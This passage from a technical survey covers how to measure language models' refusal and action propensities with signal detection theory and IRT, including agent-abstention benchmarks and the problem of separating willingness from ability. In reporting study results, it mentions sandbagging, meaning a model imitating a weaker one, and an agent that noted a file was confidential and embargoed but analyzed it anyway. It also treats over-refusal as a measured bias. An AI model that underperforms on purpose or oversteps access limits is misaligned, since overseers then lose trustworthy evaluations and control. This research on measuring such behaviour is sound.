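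Small samples cause another distortion. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, analysts commonly add half a response to the number of refusals and one to the number of items. With 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, each asked once, a model that made no errors would have a c of −0.13. With 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests, its c would be 0.19. The two values differ only because of the correction. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore repeated their analysis with the same 28 requests for every model. The estimates of d′ changed, but the prompts still affected the criterion more than d′.

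### Agents that should stop

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 17 models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They built 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair but not the other, which has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing tool or two sources that contradict each other. A hit is a refusal or a request for clarification on the changed task, so a positive c means a bias toward acting.

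All 17 models had a positive c, from 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash. Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the models differ in judgment as well as in readiness to act. The table compares pairs of models from four developers.

| Models | Stopped correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | 52% → 43% | 1.27 → 1.32 | 0.49 → 0.76 |
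| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 68% → 61% | 1.37 → 1.78 | 0.13 → 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → 3.1 Pro | 44% → 65% | 1.49 → 2.06 | 0.85 → 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 66% → 79% | 1.46 → 1.73 | 0.29 → 0.01 |

The newer DeepSeek and GPT models both stopped correctly less often than the older ones because they had become readier to act. DeepSeek's sensitivity was almost unchanged, and GPT-5.5's improved, but an evaluator who saw only the percentages of correct stops might conclude that both models' judgment had worsened. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's pattern is to be expected from training that rewards action, though they had no direct evidence about how DeepSeek trained the model. The differences within the Gemini and Claude pairs are harder to attribute to progress between generations, because the models in each pair also differ in size.

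Liu and colleagues consider the criterion the clearest difference between developers. It averaged 0.20 for Anthropic's models, 0.25 for OpenAI's, 0.51 for the open-weight models and 0.70 for Google's. However, the groups also ran in different agent software. When Liu and colleagues moved Opus 4.7 to the software used for the open-weight models, it stopped correctly on 92 percent of tasks instead of 79 percent, and passed 70 percent of the should-act tasks instead of 76 percent. The company serving the model also changed, but part of the difference in criterion between developers could come from the software.

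A model that stops without reporting a problem can also be scored as eager to act. Kimi K2.5 has a criterion (c) of 0.53, which suggests a strong bias toward acting. But in 37.6 percent of the runs where it should have stopped, it took no critical action and only failed to say that anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count these runs as misses because a silent stop gives the user nothing to act on. That is reasonable for rating a product, but it makes c a poor measure of how ready Kimi is to act.

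Sensitivity, d′, measures how differently a model behaves on the two kinds of task, so a low value does not mean that the model failed to notice the problem. A model that recognized every problem and ignored them all would have a d′ of zero. In one task, GPT-5.4 remarked that a file was confidential and embargoed, then wrote the analysis anyway. In 74 percent of failures on tasks where the problem appeared only along the way, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output.

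Liu and colleagues also added a demanding instruction to the system prompts of three models, telling them to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to stop if they found any. The criterion fell from 0.85 to 0.24 for Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.76 to 0.40 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 0.01 to −0.65 for Opus 4.7. Sensitivity rose by 0.4 to 0.5 for the first two, perhaps because the instruction listed what to look for, but hardly changed for Opus. Opus had been close to neutral, and the extra caution reduced the share of pairs on which it got both tasks right from 59 to 51 percent.

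### Graded evidence

The criterion's zero point depends on the benchmark, because it is the midpoint between the averages for harmless and harmful requests. Suppose harmless requests average 0 on a fixed evidence scale, harmful ones average 2, and a model refuses above 1. The model then has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If the designers replace the harmful requests with blatant ones that average 4, the midpoint moves to 2. The model still refuses above 1, but its c is now −1, as if it had become much readier to refuse. This makes criteria from different benchmarks hard to compare.

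Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, replaced the two labels with a graded score. They wrote 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool in some physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. The room's state v is a whole number, with 0 as the goal, and the tool adds an amount m, which can be negative. The evidence for acting is how much closer the tool brings the room to the goal:

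ΔU = |v| − |v + m|.

A very dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so ΔU is 2 − 0 = 2 and the right answer is yes. In a dangerously wet room, at 3, the humidifier gives 3 − 5 = −2 and the answer is no. For each language model, Dong and colleagues then fitted

P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)),

where the slope a is the sensitivity and τ is the criterion. A "yes" here means acting, so a positive τ is a bias against acting, the reverse of the sign in AgentAbstain. On half of the questions, Qwen3-8B had a slope of 0.47 and a τ of 2.33. The equation predicts that it will approve 46 percent of actions that help by two steps and 12 percent of those that harm by two.

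Dong and colleagues could estimate the criterion well for 21 models, 18 of which were biased against acting. Sensitivity mostly rose with model size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of 2.18 and −1.10.

Some of the models' apparent caution was only a preference for the word "no". To test for this, Dong and colleagues also asked questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where answering "no" means choosing to act. If a model's criterion is 4 with the usual wording and −3 with the reversed wording, its threshold for acting is the average, 0.5, and its preference for "no" is half the difference, 3.5. Four of the 16 models they tested had roughly this pattern. The other 12 were still biased against acting after the correction.

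The graded scale added less than expected because the models' answers depended on whether an action helped, but hardly on how much. A simple step function therefore predicted the answers as well as the curve did, and an analyst could calculate τ almost exactly from the ordinary c and d′. For 9 of the 21 models, τ is an extrapolation because the rate of "yes" never reached one half.

Dong and colleagues also showed that the criterion (τ) can move without much change in sensitivity (the slope). They shifted a model's internal activations in a direction associated with "yes", then trained an unshifted copy to match the shifted model's answers. In Qwen3-8B, this training moved τ from 2.33 to −2.11 but raised the slope only from 0.47 to 0.55. After training, the model would approve 91 percent of actions that help by two steps and 52 percent of those that harm by two. None of the four models trained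 this way had a significant change in slope, though for Qwen3-8B and Mistral the data were also consistent with a modest change. The training also made the models readier to act on six other benchmarks.

Yet a model's τ did not predict its criterion c well on other benchmarks. Across models, the correlation between the two was −0.01 on When2Call, a test of when to use software tools, and near zero on two of the other three benchmarks. Sensitivity did correlate on three of the four. The refusal strictness factor suggests that readiness to refuse carries over between tests of harmful requests, but these results give little reason to expect a model's caution about humidifiers to extend to other things.

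### Labels, spread and dimensions

All these estimates treat the labels as correct. Suppose the moderate model's developer forbids help with a tenth of the requests labeled harmless, and the model refuses 90 percent of those. Its false-alarm rate becomes 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.27, c falls from −0.22 to −0.33, and d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.89. The model would look readier to refuse and worse at judging, although it follows its developer's policy as accurately as before. An analyst can check for this by having people relabel the harmless requests that models refuse most often. In *AgentAbstain*, three annotators rated 94 to 98 percent of 100 sampled pairs as well designed. Dong and colleagues deliberately added errors to their tool annotations, which moved the criteria toward acting, so such errors can't explain why most models leaned away from acting.

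The formulas for d′ and c also require the evidence to have the same spread for both kinds of item. In the earlier example, the model refuses when the evidence is above 1, and the evidence averages 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. If the benchmark's designers choose more varied harmful requests, so that their spread doubles, the hit rate falls from 0.84 to 0.69 and c rises from 0 to 0.25. The model seems less ready to refuse, even though its threshold hasn't moved. If the model then lowers its threshold to 0, its measured d′ drops from 1.5 to 1.0, so a change in readiness looks partly like a loss of judgment.

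A single pair of H and FA can't reveal unequal spreads. An analyst needs several thresholds, for example from confidence ratings, and then plots z(H) against z(FA). The slope s of the resulting line is the spread for should-answer items divided by the spread for should-decline items. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses a measure of sensitivity that allows for this, which is equivalent to

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s·z(FA)).

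In the example with the doubled spread, s is 0.5 and dₐ is 1.26 at both thresholds.

Unequal spreads are common in at least one related task. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used the probabilities that three small models assigned to their answers to separate right answers from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. He had expected a higher (more random) temperature to change only the criterion, but it also raised measured sensitivity even as the models got more answers wrong. The slope for refusals could be different, but it need not be 1, and Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed equal spreads when they drew their curves. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, unequal spreads distorted a measure of self-knowledge borrowed from human research. The measure ranked language models almost exactly by their slopes (a correlation of 0.95), so it reflected the spreads rather than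 self-knowledge.

The assumption that all the evidence lies on one dimension may be the hardest to defend. Suppose the strict model differs from the moderate one only in that alarming words, such as "kill" in a harmless question about a computer process, add 0.62 to its evidence for refusing. If every request on the test contains such words, the strict model will refuse more harmful and harmless requests, and its c will be 0.62 lower with no change in d′, which is almost exactly the difference between the two models in the first table. But it would refuse requests without alarming words no more readily than the moderate model. Testing both models on such requests would show whether the strict one is generally reluctant or only reacts to certain words.

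Agents also seem to rely on more than one kind of evidence. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each got both tasks right on 50 percent of the pairs with ambiguous instructions. On pairs with contradictory instructions, Opus got both right 69 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 got both right 19 percent of the time. A single d′ for each model averages over such differences, and a benchmark with more contradictions would widen the gap between the two models. *Does sadness impair color perception?* (2016), a critique of a psychology experiment, recommends general recognition theory, a multidimensional version of signal detection theory, for tasks with more than two responses. That theory might suit agents that can act, refuse or ask a question, but fitting it would take far more data than one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. It would be simpler to calculate d′ and c separately for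 each kind of problem and check whether the models rank in the same order.

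## Estimating propensities from annotated items

A model can have either too much or too little of some propensities. A financial adviser, for example, can fail by gambling or by avoiding every risk. Signal detection theory doesn't suit these propensities because it divides items into those a model should decline and those it should answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each item a band, the range of a propensity within which a model is likely to succeed.

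One annotated item offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2 percent chance of $515. The right choice is the $500, since the gamble is worth only $387 on average. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to +3 (extremely risk-averse), the item's band is [−1, +3]. A mildly risk-seeking model should still take the $500, but a strongly risk-seeking one would gamble. The band extends to +3 because even extreme risk aversion favors the guaranteed $500.

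### The two-sided model

Let θ now stand for a model's propensity instead of its ability, and let an item's band run from L to U. The simplest equation multiplies two logistic curves:

P = σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)).

The first curve rises as θ passes L, and the second falls as θ passes U. With the band [−1, 1] and a slope of 1, their product gives even a model in the middle of the band only a 0.73 × 0.73, or 53 percent, chance of success. This is wrong because a narrow band should make an item less tolerant of bias without making an unbiased model fail. Suppose a model has to pick the pot with more money, and a red pot holds $100. An unbiased model picks the blue pot whether it holds $101 or $200, but even a slight preference for red causes a failure at $101, while only a strong one does at $200.

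Romero-Alvarado and colleagues fix this by making the curves steeper for narrow bands and rescaling the product so that it peaks at 1. With r as half the width of the band,

P = σ(a′(θ − L)) × σ(a′(U − θ)) / σ(a′r)², where a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1.

For the band [−1, 1] and a = 1, r is 1, a′ is e (about 2.72) and the divisor is 0.938², or 0.88.

| θ | First curve | Second curve | Probability of success |
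|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.062 | 0.07 |

The probabilities at −1 and −2 are the same as at 1 and 2. The probability of success at the ends of a band is meant to be about 50 percent, as it is on an ordinary item when ability equals difficulty. With a = 1, it is between 50 and 57 percent whatever the band's width.

As U goes to infinity, the second curve and the divisor both approach 1, and a′ approaches a. The equation then reduces to σ(a(θ − L)), the two-parameter ability equation with L as the difficulty. Ability is therefore a special case in which a model can't have too much of the trait.

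The analyst estimates θ by finding the value that makes a model's successes and failures most probable, given the bands. If a model usually passes items whose bands end at +2 but fails those whose bands end at +1, its θ is between 1 and 2.

### Where the bands come from

Ordinary IRT estimates an item's difficulty from how other models did on it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead have a language model read each item and assign it a band using a written rubric. If the bands are correct, one model's answers are enough to estimate its θ. Assuming that item demands are known is therefore one of several ways to identify a trait.

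This method is adapted from ADeLe, a set of items that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) annotated for ability in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. Five people rated a sample of the items and agreed well with one another (an average index of 0.83). They then reached a consensus, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's ratings.

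A model's ability on an ADeLe scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items where no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It got 62 percent of the relevant items right, and adding 500 copies of each of the hardest ones would lower its accuracy to below 40 percent but leave its ability at 4.3. As with ordinary IRT, though, this measures ability only if the model earnestly tried to answer the items.

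For propensities, GPT-4.1 identified the unbiased option, then worked outward from 0 in each direction, judging at each whole-number level whether a model with that much bias would still choose that option more than half the time. The last "yes" in each direction set that end of the band. If a model at +1 would usually pass an item and a model at +2 would usually fail it, the 50 percent point is somewhere between them, but the equation puts it at about +1. Estimates may therefore be pulled toward zero by about half a level.

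To keep ability from affecting the results, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy items, about 350 for each of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving confident answers about things one doesn't know). Ultracrepidarianism is the closest of the four to willingness, because a model with too little of it declines questions it could answer. Each item has two options that each appeal to a different kind of bias, and a third that a strongly biased model should never pick.

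If the items aren't easy enough, the equation makes a model's errors look like bias. Suppose an unbiased model makes arithmetic mistakes on a fifth of items with the band [−1, 1]. Its success rate is 0.80 instead of 1.00, and the θ that fits this rate is about 0.67 or −0.67. Small models might well make mistakes when comparing $500 with 75.2 percent of $515. The analyst could allow for such mistakes by multiplying the equation by a separate probability of success given ability, as the two-step model does, but would then have to estimate ability from other items.

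### Seven graded prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on 12 models by trying to change their propensities. They used seven system prompts, ranging from an absolute preference in one direction (−3) through no systematic preference (0) to an absolute preference in the other (+3). With the +2 prompt for risk aversion, for example, they told the model to take the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. They also ran each model with no system prompt.

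In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the prompted level and the estimated θ had a correlation of at least 0.90. The estimates followed the prompts most closely for the color preference, where all 12 models reached that level, and least closely for extraversion, where only 4 did. Estimates can correlate highly with the prompted levels and still differ from them. Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.95 on ultracrepidarianism, but its estimates ranged only from −1.64 to −0.18, so it stayed on the cautious side even when prompted to be extremely overconfident. It may have resisted the prompt or lacked the ability to follow it.

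The lowest correlations were 0.12 for Nemotron on extraversion, and 0.30 and 0.41 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on extraversion and risk aversion. GPT-4o's correlation on extraversion was 0.60, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe as resistance to the prompts, but this is due to a single failed fit. When GPT-4o was prompted to be extremely introverted, the estimate was +1.44 on a scale from −3 to +3, with a standard error of 1.96 that makes it nearly useless. Without that estimate, the correlation is 0.99. The same problem lowered Gemma 3's correlation from 0.95 to 0.62.

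The most extreme failure was an estimate of −13.68 ± 393 for o1 when it was prompted for the lowest level of ultracrepidarianism. Once θ is far below every band, the equation predicts failure on every item, so −13 and −100 fit equally well. (Similarly, Model A's willingness had no finite estimate because the model never declined.) The o1 fit had a pseudo-R² of 1.00, the highest possible, so a perfect fit doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of the trait.

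Some estimates of default propensities are also doubtful. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say that o1 leans introverted without a system prompt, at −0.94, but the standard error is again 1.96 and the pseudo-R² is 0.00. A 95 percent interval would run from about −4.8 to 2.9, nearly the whole scale. A small standard error doesn't guarantee a good estimate either, since GPT-4o's default risk aversion was −1.34 ± 0.02 with a pseudo-R² slightly below zero.

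Several estimates had the wrong sign, and three were at the opposite extreme from the prompt. When prompted to be extremely introverted, Nemotron was estimated at +2.74 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking at +3.16, both extremely extraverted. When prompted to strongly prefer risk, Qwen3-4B-Thinking was estimated at +3.64, which is extremely risk-averse. The standard errors were only 0.14 to 0.26. The signs may be wrong because the likelihood uses only whether an answer was right. A model at −2 and a model at +2 are equally likely to fail an item with the band [−1, 1], so only items with bands not centered on zero can distinguish them. If a model fails nearly all of those items too, a negative and a positive estimate may both fit the data well, and the standard error describes the uncertainty around only one of them. Recording which wrong option the model chose would help determine the sign.

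### Predicting success on other items

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues next tested whether the annotations help predict which items a model will get right. They used 360 questions with accompanying passages. Half could be answered from the passage, and for the rest the correct response was to say that the passage didn't contain the answer. A model with too little ultracrepidarianism should fail the answerable questions, and one with too much should fail the unanswerable ones.

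For each model, a random forest, which is a classifier that averages many decision trees, predicted success from an item's annotations. One version used only the 18 ADeLe scales, a second used the scales plus the item's band for ultracrepidarianism, and a third used the scales plus the bands for all four propensities. The table shows each version's average AUROC for telling successes from failures.

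| Prompted level of ultracrepidarianism | ADeLe scales only | Plus ultracrepidarianism | Plus all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Adding the ultracrepidarianism band raised average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, although AUROC rose in only 18 of the 27 combinations of model and prompt with published results. The band's width also mattered, since replacing each band with its midpoint lowered AUROC by 0.012 to 0.017, depending on the rounding method. A midpoint of 0 could mean either that only an unbiased model will succeed or that the propensity is irrelevant, and the width distinguishes the two.

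The second test used six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure propensities, including questions from the LSAT and SAT. It covered 12 models from four families and compared classifiers given only the ADeLe scales with classifiers also given bands for three propensities (color preference was left out). Adding the bands raised AUROC by 0.0015 (p = 0.38) when the classifiers had trained on other items from the same six benchmarks, and by 0.019 (p = 0.0068) when they had trained on five benchmarks and had to predict the sixth. In the latter case, predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models.

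A gain of 0.019 means that the classifier correctly ranks about 19 more of every 1,000 pairs of a success and a failure. The gain is more useful on a new benchmark than on a familiar one. The p-value makes the gain look more certain than it is, because the test treats the 12 models as independent, although many are closely related and all were tested on the same six benchmarks. The result could be different with another six benchmarks.

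These tests also don't show that a model's estimated propensity predicts its behavior elsewhere, although the abstract claims it does. The classifiers used the items' bands, not the models' θ. The bands on the 360 questions may have helped mainly by indicating which ones were unanswerable. A direct test would estimate θ from the easy items, put it into the two-sided equation with the bands of new items, and compare the predicted successes with the actual ones.

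### Prompted personas

The estimates usually respond when someone uses graded prompts to change a model's behavior. The estimate without a system prompt is a better guide to the model's own propensity, because even a neutral prompt can move the estimate a long way. Llama 3.2's risk aversion was −2.79 with no system prompt and +1.33 when the prompt asked for no systematic preference. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, likewise warn that even asking for a medium level of a personality trait changes a model's default personality.

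A model can also play a role while keeping its usual description of itself. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B readily took on human personas but could still say that it was a language model when asked directly. A prompted θ is best understood as a property of the model and its prompt together. The estimate is still useful to a company that will deploy the model with that prompt.

A model prompted to show a trait is an imperfect stand-in for one trained to have it, because prompting and training have somewhat different side effects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) increased one trait at a time in three models, using prompts, examples or further training, and measured the effect on 23 other traits. The average side effect was typically about a quarter as large as the intended effect. One side effect was that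 models trained to be cooperative also complied with more harmful requests. The side effects of system prompts had a correlation of only 0.58 with those of fine-tuning on example answers.

Prompts can also change scores on tests of ability. Fitz and colleagues found that prompts for low conscientiousness reduced some models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and described this as reduced capability. But the prompts told the models to be extremely lazy and careless. If the models were following those instructions, they weren't making an earnest attempt, and their ability may not have changed.

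### The propensity battery and annotation error

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026), Romero, Li and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, need for power and the Big Five personality traits. They released a rubric for each, along with 8,376 items written by GPT-4o. Each item has a stored band based on the two neighboring levels it was written to separate. GPT-5.1 then assigned bands without seeing the stored ones.

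GPT-5.1's band matched the stored band exactly at both ends for 30.5 percent of items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2 percent. Exact agreement ranged from 62.1 percent for cooperativeness to 6.2 percent for psychopathy. It was only 8 to 9 percent for items whose stored band stopped at 0, because GPT-5.1 tended to extend those bands past 0. The rubrics may partly explain the disagreement, because they assign an upper end of +2 to tasks that a model will fail if its bias reaches +2, whereas the stored bands assign it to items that a model at +2 should still pass.

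An error of one level matters on a scale with only seven. If an annotator places both ends of every band one level too high, the estimated θ will also be one level too high, and the fit will be just as good. Repeating the annotation with the same language model may not reveal this, because the model can make the same errors each time. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models such shared errors, one language model rated the difficulty of all 250 items at the two lowest levels. Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. *RIDE* (2025) compared human ratings of the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions with the error rates of 35 language models and found a correlation of only 0.34.

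Romero and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison tests only consistency, since there is no ground truth for the bands and the same rubrics were used both to write and to annotate the items. They also haven't yet estimated θ for any model. The battery's main contribution is a common set of rubrics that other researchers can apply to existing benchmarks and test against models' behavior.

None of the 28 rubrics covers refusal. An analyst could write one with a scale from extreme compliance (−3) to extreme refusal (+3). A clearly harmful request might have the band [−1, +3], since only a very compliant model would fail it. A harmless request that sounds dangerous might have the band [−3, +1]. The analyst could then use both kinds of request together to estimate how readily a model refuses, while allowing some requests to be more clear-cut than others.

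## Assumptions that allow the two to be separated

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treated item demands as known, which is one of the assumptions that can help separate willingness from ability. For each assumption, an analyst has to ask how far it separates the two and whether the data could show that it is wrong.

### Pass-or-fail scores

When withheld attempts count as fails, the pass rate is the probability of an earnest attempt, w, times the probability that the attempt succeeds, a (which in this section is not an item's discrimination):

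P = w × a.

If the pass rate is willingness times ability, a pass rate of 0.45 could come from a willingness of 0.9 and an ability of 0.5, or the reverse. If both can vary by item, any ability *a* from 0.45 to 1 fits, with a willingness of 0.45/*a*.

Bayesian software will give an estimate anyway. Suppose the analyst first treats all values of w and a between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and an enormous sample then puts the pass rate at exactly 0.45. The estimate of a will be 0.69, with a 95 percent interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and more data won't narrow the interval. San Martín, Rolin and Castro (2013) explain in *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter* that data can update an unidentified parameter only through quantities that the data do identify, which in this case is the product of w and a.

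Willingness and ability can be separated if willingness, w, is the same for every item and some items are so easy that any earnest attempt succeeds. The pass rate on the easy items then equals w. If a model passes 90 percent of the easy items and 45 percent of the hard ones, its willingness is 0.9 and its ability on the hard items is 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. If it passes only 50 percent of the easy items and still passes 45 percent of the hard ones, its willingness is 0.5 and its ability on the hard items is 0.9.

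A calculation that assumes constant willingness fails if willingness falls as items get harder. A model might attempt 90 percent of the easy items and pass every one it attempts, but attempt only 50 percent of the hard items and pass 90 percent of those. It would pass 90 percent of all the easy items and 45 percent of all the hard ones. An analyst who assumed that it also attempted 90 percent of the hard items would estimate its ability on them at 0.5 instead of 0.9.

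The same ambiguity can affect a whole curve. The table shows three explanations of the pass rates predicted by σ(1 − b).

| Difficulty b | Pass rate | Only ability falls | Only willingness falls | Both fall equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | w = 1, a = 0.88 | w = 0.88, a = 1 | w = a = 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.50 | w = 1, a = 0.50 | w = 0.50, a = 1 | w = a = 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.12 | w = 1, a = 0.12 | w = 0.12, a = 1 | w = a = 0.35 |

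A model that could solve every problem but imitated a weaker one would match the fourth column. Willingness could also fall with difficulty for more ordinary reasons. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 abstentions by models trained with penalties for wrong answers. Of these abstentions, 59 percent cited a lack of time or the effort involved, and only 23 percent described the problem as too hard.

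### Two explanations of Model B

Recording when a model declines to answer removes some of the ambiguity, but Model B's 45 right answers, 5 wrong answers and 50 declines still have more than one explanation.

One assumption is that the two-step model holds and all items are equally hard. Another is that B declines only items it would get wrong. Under this second assumption, B would get 55 items wrong if it attempted them all, and it would identify and decline 50 of those.

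| | Declining unrelated to the answer | Declines only would-be wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of declining an item it would get right | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chance of declining an item it would get wrong | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Predicted right, wrong and declined | 45, 5, 50 | 45, 5, 50 |
| Predicted right if it had to answer everything | 90 | 45 |

Both explanations fit perfectly and have the same likelihood, and more data of the same kind wouldn't separate them.

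Real language models can be close to either case. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions from retrieved documents or abstain if the documents didn't contain the answer. The model got 53.84 percent right on questions it chose to answer, but only 10.94 percent on those it had abstained from when it was made to answer them. The results of Kumaran and colleagues imply that the corresponding figures for GPT-4o are about 69 and 60 percent, although their questions had four options, so guessing alone would get 25 percent. B's total would be about 50 if it did as well on its declined items as Qwen did, and about 75 if it did as well as GPT-4o.

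A model's stated reasons for abstaining may not help an analyst choose between these explanations. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the stated reasons were similar for abstentions that avoided an error and for abstentions on problems that models trained with lower penalties often solved.

### A general limit

Model B is an example of a general result. Statisticians call data "missing at random" if, given the observed values, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the missing values. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) shows that any model in which missingness depends on the missing values has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the observed data equally well.

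The probability that any fitted model assigns to the complete data is a product of three factors: the probability of the pattern of missing entries, the probability of the observed values given that pattern, and the probability of the missing values given the pattern and the observed values. The third factor doesn't affect the fit, because the likelihood sums over all possible missing values and the factor's probabilities sum to one. The analyst can therefore replace it with a distribution that depends only on the observed values. For Model B, this means replacing a success rate of zero on the declined items with the 90 percent observed on the attempted ones. The result is the other explanation, which predicts 90 instead of 45.

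In *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) prove that the original construction by Molenberghs and colleagues yields data missing at random only under an additional condition, which B does not meet. The construction takes the replacement from the fitted model's overall distribution, which for B would mean a 45 percent success rate on the declined items. B's total would then be 67.5, and it would decline 33 percent of the items it would get right and 85 percent of those it would get wrong, so declining would still depend on the answer. When the condition fails, the distribution of the complete data has to change too. Morikawa and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a counterpart always exists when there are finitely many possible responses, as in a score matrix, if nothing restricts that distribution. For benchmarks, the counterpart may therefore fit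 equally well but imply a different ability.

The result also covers models in which latent traits link the responses to the missingness, such as the two-step model with a correlation ρ between ability and willingness. A better fit when ρ is allowed to differ from zero is evidence of a correlation only if the model's equations are right. The counterpart usually won't have the form of an IRT model, which may be a theoretical reason to reject it, but not one based on the data.

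The choice between such models can change the estimate a lot. In a survey before Slovenia's independence plebiscite, many people answered "don't know". Nine models of these missing answers gave estimates from 74.1 to 89.2 percent for the share who would attend and vote yes. The actual share was 88.5 percent, close to the 89.2 percent obtained by assuming that the answers were missing at random, and Molenberghs and colleagues count this in favor of that assumption. But Sadinle and Reiter (2016), in *Itemwise conditionally independent nonresponse modeling for incomplete multivariate data*, point out that support for independence was rising during the survey, so the result is a poor check on any of the models.

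### Anchor items

An anchor item is one on which willingness or ability is known in advance. If no model has a reason to decline an item, willingness w is 1 and the pass rate equals ability. To estimate ability on other items from this pass rate, the analyst has to assume that the same ability trait θ governs both sets of items and has to know how hard the other items are.

Suppose a model's θ is 1, as estimated from ordinary chemistry questions that no model declines. A second model, which has no refusal training, has a θ of 0 and passes 50 percent of a set of hazardous chemistry questions, so their difficulty is 0. The first model should then pass σ(1), or 73 percent, of the hazardous questions if it attempts them all. If it passes only 44 percent, its willingness on those questions is 0.44/0.73, or about 0.6.

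The assumption fails if a model's ability in ordinary chemistry doesn't predict its ability in hazardous chemistry well. For example, the developer may have removed hazardous material from the training data. The model might then attempt every question and still pass only 44 percent, and the analyst would mistake missing knowledge for reluctance. Adding more ordinary questions would make the estimate of θ more precise without correcting this mistake.

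Other anchors have a known success rate of zero. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents multiple-choice science questions in two versions, one with the correct option and one where another wrong option replaces it. Without the correct option, any attempt must fail and abstaining is the only right response. The paper tested eight models on 194 questions, three times in each version, and collected 9,312 responses. Comparing the versions shows how much a model's abstention depends on whether a right answer is available. But a more knowledgeable model may see that every option is wrong where a weaker one picks the most plausible, so abstention on these anchors depends on knowledge as well as willingness.

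### Guessing and ceilings

Anchors also solve a problem with the floors and ceilings in the four-parameter IRT equation. Without guessing, and with all discriminations equal to 1, the equation becomes

P = d × σ(θ − b),

where d is the ceiling. This is the product model with a willingness that depends on the item but is the same for every language model. Because ability now has to follow a fixed curve, one might expect the responses to identify d, but they may not. Consider these pass rates.

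| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Weaker model | 0.29 | 0.17 |

One analyst might conclude that both models decline item 1 a third of the time and item 2 half the time. The ceilings would then be 2/3 and 1/2, the difficulties −1.10 and −0.69, and the abilities 0 and −1.39. Another might conclude that neither model ever declines. Both ceilings would then be 1, the difficulties −0.69 and 0, and the abilities −0.69 and −1.61. Both sets of numbers reproduce the whole table, but they differ by more than a choice of origin, since the gap in ability is 1.39 in the first and 0.92 in the second. Adding more items won't resolve the ambiguity if all of them might have ceilings below 1.

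Swapping passes and fails turns this problem into one about guessing, because the ceiling becomes a floor. Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, imagine two psychometricians whose models fit the same test data perfectly. Frederick concludes that students guess, while George concludes that nobody guesses and that the weakest students never took the test. They suggest offering a "don't know" option, which could provide data that only one of the theories explains. Recording declines separately can provide such data for benchmarks.

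San Martín and colleagues proved that if all items have equal discrimination, fixing one item's guessing parameter and difficulty at zero is enough to identify everyone's ability and all the other items' parameters. In the mirror-image case, where models decline items instead of guessing, the analyst needs one item that no model ever declines, and can set its difficulty to zero. A model's ability θ is then its log odds of passing that item, so a model that passes it in 73 of 100 runs has a θ of about 1. If abilities instead come from a distribution of known shape, fixing one guessing parameter is enough. If the shape is unknown, no finite number of items identifies the distribution.

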